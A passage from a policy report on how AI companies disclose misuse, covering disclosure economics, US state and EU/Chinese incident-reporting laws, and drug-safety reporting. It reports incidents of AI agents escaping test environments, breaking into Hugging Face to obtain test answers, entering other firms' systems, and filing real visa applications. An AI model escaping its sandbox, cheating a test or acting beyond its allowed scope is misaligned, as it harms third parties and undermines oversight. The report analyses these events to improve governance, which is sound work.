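(½ × ½ + *t*/2 × *t*/2) ÷ (½ + *t*/2) = *t*

which simplifies to

*t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0

and gives *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Measured companies with records below 0.41 stay silent. Of every ten silent companies, about seven have measured nothing and three are hiding a bad result. Buyers treat all ten as if their record were 0.41, although the three in hiding average only about 0.21.

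As more companies measure their records, the range of bad records they can hide narrows. If 90% had measured, the cut-off below which companies stay silent would fall to about 0.24, and at 99% it would be about 0.09. Under Dye's assumptions, a government could therefore get most bad records disclosed by requiring every company to measure, even if it required none to publish. The public would have to know that every company had measured, because otherwise a silent company could still claim that it hadn't.

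Dye's explanation fits xAI and Mistral fairly well, because outsiders cannot tell whether either company has misuse findings to publish. It explains less well why OpenAI doesn't publish denominators. OpenAI surely knows how many people use ChatGPT and how many conversations its software flags, and outsiders know that it has these figures. By Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, readers should take their omission as a bad sign.

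The likelier explanation is that publishing such figures hurts the company that does it, which these simple models leave out. If OpenAI announced that one conversation in 10,000 involved serious misuse, critics and plaintiffs would quote the number, while competitors with worse rates could stay silent. Publishing would also give away commercially valuable figures on usage. The first company to publish would bear these harms alone, while much of the benefit would go to regulators and researchers.

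Even OpenAI may not know its true rate of misuse, because its detection software misses some cases. The companies that know the most about misuse may never have measured how common it is.

### What changes when a report is compulsory

A legal duty replaces the judgement of buyers with the threat of a penalty. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), analysed when people who have broken the law will turn themselves in. Applied to a company with a duty to report, the rule is that it reports if

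cost of reporting ≤ chance of detection × penalty

California's law on frontier AI allows a penalty of up to 1 million dollars per violation. If the authorities discover 5% of the cases that companies conceal and impose the maximum penalty for each, concealing a case costs a company 50,000 dollars on average. A company that cares only about money will report a case if doing so costs less than that, and conceal it otherwise.

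A form and an hour of a lawyer's time would cost far less than 50,000 dollars. But a report can also bring bad publicity, an investigation or a lawsuit. If a company expects one report to cost it 2 million dollars in court, better detection by the regulator won't make reporting worthwhile, because not reporting would cost the company only 1 million dollars even if it were certain to be caught.

Kaplow and Shavell proposed charging offenders who come forward slightly less than the expected cost of staying silent. In this example, a company that confessed a breach would pay just under 50,000 dollars. Breaking the law would remain about as expensive, so the deterrent would hardly change, and the authorities would no longer have to investigate those who confessed. This works less well for AI misuse. A company that reports a dangerous user may have broken no law, and much of what it fears comes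 from courts and newspapers, whose reactions a regulator cannot soften.

### Why it can pay not to look

A company can only report misuse it has found. If a duty to report begins when the company discovers a case, the company can avoid that duty by discovering fewer cases.

Suppose monitoring would find 20 reportable cases a year, and each report costs the company $200,000 in lawyers, publicity and follow-up questions. The authorities again have a 5% chance of discovering a concealed case.

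| | Penalty of 1 million dollars | Penalty of 10 million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of concealing one case | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Cost of reporting one case | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| What the company does with a case it finds | Conceals it | Reports it |
| Yearly cost of 20 cases, if it looks | 1 million | 4 million |
| Yearly cost under the reporting duty, if it does not look | 0 | 0 |

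Under the higher penalty, a company that monitors its users reports everything it finds. But the penalty also raises the cost of finding anything from 1 million to 4 million dollars a year. A government that responds to poor reporting by raising the fine for concealment could therefore end up with companies that know less about misuse.

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits create a similar incentive. If OpenAI had never scanned for violence, it would have had nothing to notify the authorities about. The plaintiffs could still have sued it for failing to look, but they would have had to prove what a search would have found.

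The zeros in the table don't account for other reasons to monitor. Misuse that a company fails to stop can kill people, ruin the company's reputation and lead to stricter laws. Most large developers monitor, and some have chosen to look for more misuse. For example, American law requires companies to report child abuse images that they find but not to search for them, yet Anthropic added its classifier for new images. The incentive not to look is probably strongest for smaller companies with little reputation to protect, and for kinds of misuse that rarely become public.

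The remedy is to require companies to monitor for misuse, and to penalize them for failing to monitor as well as for failing to report. Suppose monitoring costs 3 million dollars a year. With the 4 million for reports, a company that monitors and reports honestly pays 7 million a year. If an inspector is certain to notice that a company isn't monitoring, a yearly penalty slightly above 7 million is enough to make it start. If the inspector would notice only 5% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 140 million.

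An inspector is much more likely to notice that a company has no monitoring than that it concealed one case. Monitoring needs software, staff and logs, and the inspector can ask to see them without knowing about any particular user. Judging how well the monitoring works is harder. A company could run a classifier that catches almost nothing and say truthfully that it monitors every conversation, so the law would also have to set a standard for how much misuse the system must catch. A duty to monitor also means that companies read more of their users' conversations, which is a serious drawback. Canada's bill avoids this by not requiring proactive searches, but that leaves companies with an incentive not to look for misuse.

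### Why companies publish anyway

The rule for self-reporting implies that a company facing no duty and no penalty should not report anything when doing so has any downside for it. OpenAI and Anthropic still publish a good deal, so they must gain something from it.

Companies gain from disclosure partly because it helps them counter attackers. OpenAI notes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that groups increasingly use several AI models, and gives the example of a suspected Russian operation that asked ChatGPT for video prompts apparently meant for other models. No single company can see all of such an operation, but if one describes it, others can look for the same people among their own users. Anthropic gives this as a reason for publishing. Companies also exchange such information privately. Kolt and colleagues propose strengthening the incentive to share by letting developers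 receive safety information from others only if they contribute their own.

The aim of helping other defenders explains both what the reports contain and what they leave out. A security team at another company can use an attacker's methods, aliases and malware, but it has no use for the share of conversations that OpenAI flags or a list of cases that OpenAI's reviewers dismissed. Companies can therefore sincerely try to help other defenders and still publish almost none of the figures that a regulator needs.

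Reputation also gives companies a reason to disclose. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI's regular misuse reports among the company's achievements. It gives Anthropic a B+ for sharing information, OpenAI a B-, xAI a D and Mistral a D-. However, incident reporting is only one of ten indicators behind those grades, and there is little sign that customers use the grades to choose a chatbot. Business customers may care more, since a detailed report shows them that a company has capable investigators. Anthropic used the espionage report to encourage security teams to try AI for their own defence. But a detailed report could alarm customers who don't want their conversations read.

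Companies may also publish what would probably come out anyway. By the time Anthropic wrote about the espionage campaign, it had already told authorities, industry partners and some of the targets, any of whom could have talked. In October 2026 it disclosed an embarrassing failure, in which a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide during a test, according to Bot Mutiny. The police already had the tip in their files. In both cases the chance of discovery was much higher than 5%, so Kaplow and Shavell's rule favours disclosure. The chance is very low for a violent conversation that only the user and the company have seen.

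Finally, a company that already reports may want its competitors to do the same. In June, Anthropic (2026) called for governments to require frontier developers to disclose risks and incidents continually. The company may believe this would make AI safer, but it also has a commercial interest, because it already pays for investigators and gets bad publicity from their findings, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids both.

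## What must AI companies report by law?

An American AI company that catches a user planning a crime with its model usually has no legal duty to tell a regulator, unless the case involves child abuse images. Three states have passed laws requiring reports of "critical safety incidents", but they define the term so narrowly that it excludes nearly every case in the companies' own misuse reports.

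California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union requires reports of smaller harms than these states do. China requires companies to report users who break the law, even if those users have not hurt anyone.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Stricter rules apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous year, as explained in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies. If an incident involves a model trained with fewer operations, the law encourages a report but does not require one, however capable the model is.

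There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

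The law also defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. California Compute (2025), which reproduces a state Assembly committee's analysis, lists some exclusions, such as risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model.

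Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, a developer must report it to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which otherwise deals mostly with fires, floods and earthquakes. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The full section on reporting is available in the legal database Counsel Stack.

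The report has to contain only four things: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with the company's internal use of a model. A company could meet these requirements in half a page. The law does not require the company to say how it discovered the incident, how long the incident had gone on, or whether staff had dismissed an earlier warning, although a regulator would need those facts to judge whether the company had been careless.

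Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES must review the developers' reports, but it may choose whether to review the public's.

The public will see very little of these incident reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information for the governor and legislature, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the same risks.

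The Cal OES web page for the reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains what developers and the public can submit but does not give the number of reports received. The first annual summary may include it. The legislature would learn little from a total of zero, since it would already have heard of any incident that killed 50 people.

Enforcement is also weak. The maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million per violation, under a clause that covers only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that concealed an incident would break the law but face no fine under that clause. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. It predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports,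 whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defines a critical safety incident the same way California does. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. They will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and their reports need to contain only the four items that California requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

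New York's new office can also make rules, so it may be able to ask for more detail without waiting for the legislature. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a copy of a Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki, adds that the office will publish annual reports from 2028 and that the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger also applies in New York. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reported when the governor signed the original version. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so victims cannot sue under it.

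Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely tracking the other two laws. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, again within 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger. A summary by the software distributor Carahsoft lists the same maximum fines as in New York. Illinois is also the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028.

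From January, a developer might have to report one incident to four offices in three states, and each office would learn roughly the same few facts.

### The European Union and China

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". It generally covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed at least its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

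Kodama and Chen list the code's deadlines for a first report to the European AI Office:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must describe the chain of events, the root cause, any patterns the company found in its monitoring, and what it did or recommended in response. Companies must keep the documentation for at least five years. These requirements would help a regulator far more than California's four items. The European Commission, which runs the AI Office, gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

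A single death can be enough to require a report in Europe, whereas the second American category starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The European Act also covers incidents that lead to harm "directly or indirectly", which could include a murder that someone planned with a chatbot. But the company would first have to accept that its model had contributed, and it would have little reason to volunteer that. If the company blocked the user and nobody came to harm, there would usually be no serious incident to report.

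Article 73 of the AI Act sets similar deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Their providers must report serious incidents to national authorities, and a deployer that notices one must tell the provider. These rules mainly concern systems that fail or discriminate, so the reports would reveal little about chatbot misuse. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

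China's rule comes closest to a general duty to report misuse. Article 14 of its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, applies when a provider discovers that someone is using its service for illegal activities. The provider must warn the user or restrict, suspend or end their service, and it must keep the records and report the activity to the authorities. It must also report illegal content. The rule applies even if there is no victim, and it sets no minimum amount of damage.

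A democracy could not simply copy China's reporting duty. Chinese law forbids a good deal of political speech, so the article can require companies to report dissidents as well as fraudsters. How much such a duty threatens users depends on which crimes it covers.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | August 2023 |
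| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Signatories with the most powerful models | Providers of generative AI to the public |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious harm or cybersecurity breach | A user's illegal activity, or illegal content |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | No fixed number of days |
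| Content | Date, reasons, short description, link to internal use | As in California | Little more than date and summary | Chain of events, root cause, response | Not specified |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office | "Competent" authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Annual report from 2028 | Audit summaries from 2028 | No duty to publish incident reports | No duty to publish incident reports |
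| Maximum penalty | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars, then 3 million | 1 million dollars, then 3 million | 3% of global revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is greater | Set by other laws; can include suspension of the service |

### Which cases of misuse would the state laws catch?

The Tumbler Ridge case would not have qualified under the American definition. When OpenAI closed the attacker's account in June 2025, she had not hurt anyone, and no model had escaped control or deceived the company. Even after the killings, there were far fewer than 50 victims, and the definition of catastrophic risk does not cover conversations about gun violence.

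The 24-hour rule applies to an imminent risk of death only when "a critical safety incident poses" that risk, so the event must first fit one of the four categories. A man who tells ChatGPT that he is going to kill his former girlfriend puts her in danger without causing a critical safety incident. If OpenAI calls the police about him, it does so under its own policy.

Most cyberattacks also fall outside the definition. The law counts a cyberattack as catastrophic only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The attack must also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. In the espionage campaign of 2025, Claude did most of the tactical work, but people chose the targets and approved the break-ins. Lawyers could dispute whether spending two minutes reviewing an AI's findings is meaningful oversight, but few attacks would do enough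 harm for the answer to matter.

Scams and influence operations are usually even further from what companies must report. The EU's code requires companies to assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", but a fake think tank that spreads propaganda would not obviously cause any of the harms that the code requires companies to report by a deadline.

Biological weapons are the one kind of human misuse that state legislators clearly had in mind. Yet a company that stops someone from making such a weapon has prevented the harm that would trigger a report. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, refers to "multiple instances of apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons". SB 53 would not require the developer to report such an attempt unless it caused catastrophic harm.

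A frontier developer could therefore obey all three state laws and report nothing in a year when it closed millions of accounts. The laws also impose no general duty to search for misuse, and the deadlines start only when the developer learns of an incident. California requires large developers to send Cal OES summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months, but these cover the company's internal use of its models, not what customers do with them.

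Other American laws fill little of the gap. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, according to the Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). All 50 states also require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. Those duties fall on the company that suffers the breach. If a criminal uses a chatbot to steal customer data from a bank, the bank has to notify its customers, but the AI company generally doesn't have to tell anyone, even though it may have a record of every step.

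### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's own models caused an incident that seemed much closer to the risks the state laws were written to address. It tested whether the laws give governments useful information even about those risks. The incident was not misuse, since nobody had asked the models to attack anyone.

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. It had been testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. For the test, researchers had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests. The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

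In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, examined whether any of the three state laws would have required a report. They easily ruled out the first three categories, which require actual harm of a kind that had not occurred. Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was limited. They broke the fourth category, on deception, into three elements.

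The first question is whether the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They had bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. That sounds deceptive, but they may have just been using every available means to complete the task. The public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

The second element excludes behaviour in a test "designed to elicit" that behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company, so the exclusion arguably did not apply.

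The third condition is that the incident demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena thought was the hardest to satisfy. Better hacking skills make a disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in AI models. An incident with no injuries and limited costs is also far less severe than one that kills 50 people.

All three elements must be present, so they concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Their deeper objection is that the test is circular. A company often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or how much the risk has grown, until someone investigates. Reports are supposed to prompt that investigation, but under these laws the company needs the results before it knows whether it must report.

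California officials also said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed Governor Newsom for the gap. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later, and Wiener said Newsom should have accepted SB 1047. That bill would have required companies to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including cases in which a model acted on its own without a user's request. OpenAI might still have disputed whether the risk had increased, but it could not have cited the absence of deception as a reason not to report.

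A mandatory report might not have given California much information anyway. OpenAI's voluntary account already went beyond the four items in SB 53. Arnold and Llerena list what was still missing, including how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the break-in, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's agents had been involved in a breakout lasting months before they reached Hugging Face. The four items would not have required OpenAI to disclose this.

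OpenAI did notify the European authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The EU may therefore have received a formal report on an incident that OpenAI did not have to report to California, where it is based. But GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation, so European officials may still have had to rely on OpenAI's account.

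Other companies soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and Meta disclosed a breakout of its own. According to Constantin, none of these cases triggered California's law either.

In October, Anthropic described a case in which a model was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the department processed none of them and that Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government. The episode caused no injuries and little damage, but an agency seeking early warning of models mistakenly acting on real systems would have wanted a report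 in May.

So far, people outside the AI companies have learned of such incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that were attacked, and the developers themselves. GovAI takes this as a sign that the mandatory reporting systems have serious gaps. That seems right, although there could be confidential reports the public doesn't know about.

### How low should the threshold be?

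Arnold and Llerena want governments to hear about more incidents, and before anyone is hurt. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when no harm follows. They think the duty to report should depend on how much the government or the public would learn from an incident. A surprising event, a sign of advanced biological or hacking abilities, or a failure of a company's safeguards could be enough to require a report.

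This would probably make some misuse reportable. A user who bypassed a model's safeguards and got dangerous biological advice would have exposed a failure in them, even if the police caught him the next day. Under present laws, the developer would not have to report that failure.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, prefers a higher threshold. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published two months before the Hugging Face incident, argues that a duty to report should have a precise definition tied to "concrete thresholds or harm categories". It warns that if the definition is too broad, officials will receive so many reports that they miss the important ones, and that companies will interpret a vague definition differently, making their reports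 impossible to compare.

The forum would leave near misses and early warning signs to voluntary sharing. It also fears that companies will tell each other less if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report. This concern is reasonable, because a security team that has to call a lawyer before warning a competitor may decide not to warn them.

There is a strong case for precise reporting triggers, but the current laws use very vague ones. After several paragraphs of analysis, two lawyers were unsure how to apply "deceptive techniques" and "materially increased catastrophic risk". A much clearer rule could also be much broader. For example, the law could require a developer to report whenever its model enters another organisation's systems without permission. That rule would have covered the incidents involving Hugging Face and the three companies in Anthropic's case, without anyone having to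 decide what the models intended.

Officials could receive more reports than they can read, depending on what companies have to send. OpenAI made 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day, which a small office could handle. But if Anthropic had to report each of the 11.4 million accounts it closed in six months, officials would receive about 63,000 reports a day, too many for any office to read. A sensible law could therefore require individual reports on a few serious kinds of misuse and totals for the rest. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest that laws can require short reports on a wide range of incidents and longer ones on a narrower range.

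Another weakness of the voluntary sharing the forum prefers is that, for now, regulators will not see near misses that companies share only that way. The forum's members have had an agreement to share safety information since March 2025, and the forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements. But it has piloted the exchange only among the companies, and in May 2026 it was still exploring how to include governments.

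Some supporters of SB 53 think its narrowness is a virtue. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, praises the state for "building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". It expects the law's reports to give policymakers the information they need to refine it. The reports can do this only if they arrive before a disaster. If a rule requires a report only after 50 deaths, journalists will already have made the risk public.

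Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have two powers that would matter even if the threshold didn't change. With rulemaking authority, an agency could add new types of incidents as they appear and drop them once they are well understood. With investigative powers, it could ask follow-up questions after a serious event, because no form written in advance can cover everything.

The forum warns that short deadlines lead to unreliable reports if companies have to explain causes they have not yet worked out. Arnold and Llerena agree about timing and would let a company send a simple notice first, then the details once it has the situation under control. The EU's code already works roughly this way, with an early first report and later updates.

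Arnold and Llerena want minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies cannot avoid unwelcome findings by not looking for them. They also suggest letting companies submit anonymised and aggregated reports, so that a company does not suffer for finding a problem early. However, a regulator that does not know which company sent a report cannot check it or fine the company.

### Proposals to widen the laws

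The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, to ask California in August to extend the law to models that are still in training or evaluation. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Constantin calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to request changes to the law.

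OpenAI's proposal would have covered the company's own incident, but it would cover almost no misuse because it concerns what models do during development, before the public can use them. It would not apply if a customer used a released model to steal the same information.

Newsom's executive order has a similar limit. It told state agencies to recommend amendments by mid-November and asked them to consider widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The order cites attempts to make biological weapons as one of its reasons, but it does not ask for a definition that would cover them. Its wording is "at least the following", so the agencies could go further.

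The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include more incident reporting, independent safety testing at every stage from training to release, and a state power to order that a model be shut down immediately in an emergency. The announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments. The legislature would still have to vote to amend SB 53, and it will matter a great deal whether the new definition covers only dangerous models or also dangerous users.

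A week earlier, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a long study of how to implement SB 53. The study treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies and says California needs to ensure that "sufficient information on serious incidents" reaches the government. It also identifies how to sort incident reports as one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. That choice would matter more with a lower reporting threshold, because Cal OES would have to decide which reports to pursue.

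Congress has not created a general duty to report. Merken and Scarcella describe a federal bill that would make AI companies disclose dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Senators were also considering a proposal that would make companies show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm and let the secretary of commerce ask for evidence. This proposal might reveal more about misuse than the bill, because preventing harm includes dealing with dangerous users, and the secretary could ask how a company does so without waiting for an incident.

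The White House has moved faster. In October, its new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force, at its first formal meeting, put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents during training, but companies don't have to follow them.

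It is unclear how much of this the companies will treat as binding. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out. Britain has no general reporting duty either. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a parliamentary committee listed mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the country's AI rules.

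A federal system could also reduce what California learns. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. Developers can then comply with SB 53 by following the federal document, even if it doesn't require reports to California. If the White House process qualified, Cal OES could depend on the federal government to pass on reports that companies must now send it directly.

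## How do drug regulators learn about harms they cannot see?

Drug regulators have relied on companies' reports for decades. Trials are too small to reveal every side effect before a medicine goes on sale. A trial of 3,000 people has only about a 6% chance of including one or more cases of a reaction that affects one patient in 50,000. Once millions of people take the medicine, their doctors begin to see such cases, but the regulator does not.

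Pharmacovigilance means monitoring medicines for harmful effects after they go on sale. Governments set up national systems for it after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* (Bernaus and Bournissen, 2026) compares the rules of five large regulators and finds that the rules share most of their basic design.

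### How a report reaches the regulator

The process starts when someone suspects that a medicine has harmed a patient. The EU's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires governments to encourage doctors, pharmacists and patients to report, and to offer alternatives to web forms. In the United States, anyone can report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or to the manufacturer. About 85% of reports go to manufacturers, according to *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015), an article from Stanford's business school. A valid report needs only an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspect medicine and a suspected reaction.

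The manufacturer must report urgent cases to the regulator. In the United States, the federal regulation *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR) gives a company 15 calendar days from first hearing of a reaction that is both serious and unexpected. Serious reactions include deaths, hospital stays, lasting disabilities and birth defects. A reaction is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it or lists only a milder form. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only hepatitis. The company must also investigate each urgent case and send any new information within another 15 days. If it cannot learn more, it must keep a record of what it tried.

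The rule covers any adverse event in someone who took the drug, "whether or not considered drug related", and a company can send a report while denying that the drug caused the harm. The rule also covers intentional overdoses and drug abuse, so a company cannot leave out a case because the patient misused the product.

Other cases go into periodic reports, which American companies send every quarter for the first three years after approval and then once a year. These reports analyse the urgent cases from the same period and list what the company has done in response, such as changing the label. European periodic reports also give sales volumes and an estimate of how many people took the medicine, so the regulator can compare the number of reported cases with the number of users.

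EU law also regulates the company's safety department. Every company must always have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance available. It must also keep a master file describing its whole safety system, including subcontracted work. The file should let national authorities check every part of the system, according to the EU regulation reproduced in the legal database Lexaris. Government inspectors visit the company, which must also audit the system regularly and keep the main findings in the file until it has fixed the problems.

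The FDA also looks for harm that nobody has reported. Its Sentinel system, which began full operation in 2016, uses insurance claims and medical records covering many millions of people. Insurers and health systems keep these records on their own computers. The FDA sends them a question, such as how many people who started a certain drug went to hospital with liver injury within 90 days, and how many who started a similar drug did. The insurers and health systems run the analysis and return totals. This method, called active surveillance, can detect a problem even if no doctor suspected the drug.

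### How a regulator finds a signal

The FDA handles about 6 million reports a year on all the products it regulates. In March 2026 it launched a single database where it publishes them in real time. With so many reports, regulators use statistics to decide which combinations of drug and reaction to examine more closely, and they call these combinations signals.

One common method is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of a drug's reports that concern a particular reaction with the same share for all other drugs. Suppose the regulator has these reports:

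| | Liver injury | Any other reaction |
|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | *a* = 30 | *b* = 970 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 500 | *d* = 99,500 |

The ratio is

*a*/(*a* + *b*) ÷ *c*/(*c* + *d*) = 0.03 ÷ 0.005 = 6

If the drug's 1,000 reports resembled those for other drugs, about five would concern liver injury, but 30 do. The drug easily passes a common screening rule, which requires at least three reports, at least twice the expected number, and a statistical test that makes chance an unlikely explanation.

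The calculation counts reports and leaves out the number of patients, so the ratio does not mean that the drug makes liver injury six times as likely. If 2 million people took this drug, the 30 reports amount to 15 per million patients. Suppose a second drug has 500,000 users and 10,000 reports, 50 of which concern liver injury. Its ratio is only 1, but it has 100 reports of liver injury per million patients, more than six times the first drug's rate.

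The ratio also depends on what else people report. If patients submitted 5,000 more reports about the first drug, all of nausea, liver injury would make up 30 of 6,000 reports and the ratio would fall from 6 down to 1. The signal would disappear even though the drug was just as dangerous to the liver.

Publicity has the opposite effect. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured how long reports took to reach the FDA before and after it warned about a newly discovered reaction. For the antibiotic telithromycin, the median time from the start of the reaction to the report fell from 327.5 days to 16. For varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, it fell from 173 days to 57. If a warning about liver injury also prompted doctors to report 30 more cases, the ratio in the example would rise to almost 12 without any change in the drug.

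A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate. Staff can read the individual cases, check whether the patients had other illnesses, and use health records to compare people who took the drug with similar people who did not. The FDA also publishes lists of potential signals before reaching a conclusion. Since 2016, Congress has required the agency to publish its criteria for posting them, according to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*.

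### How much goes unreported

Most side effects are never reported to regulators. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study had used an intensive method to find reactions in a group of patients, so the reviewers could calculate what share had never entered the ordinary reporting system. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

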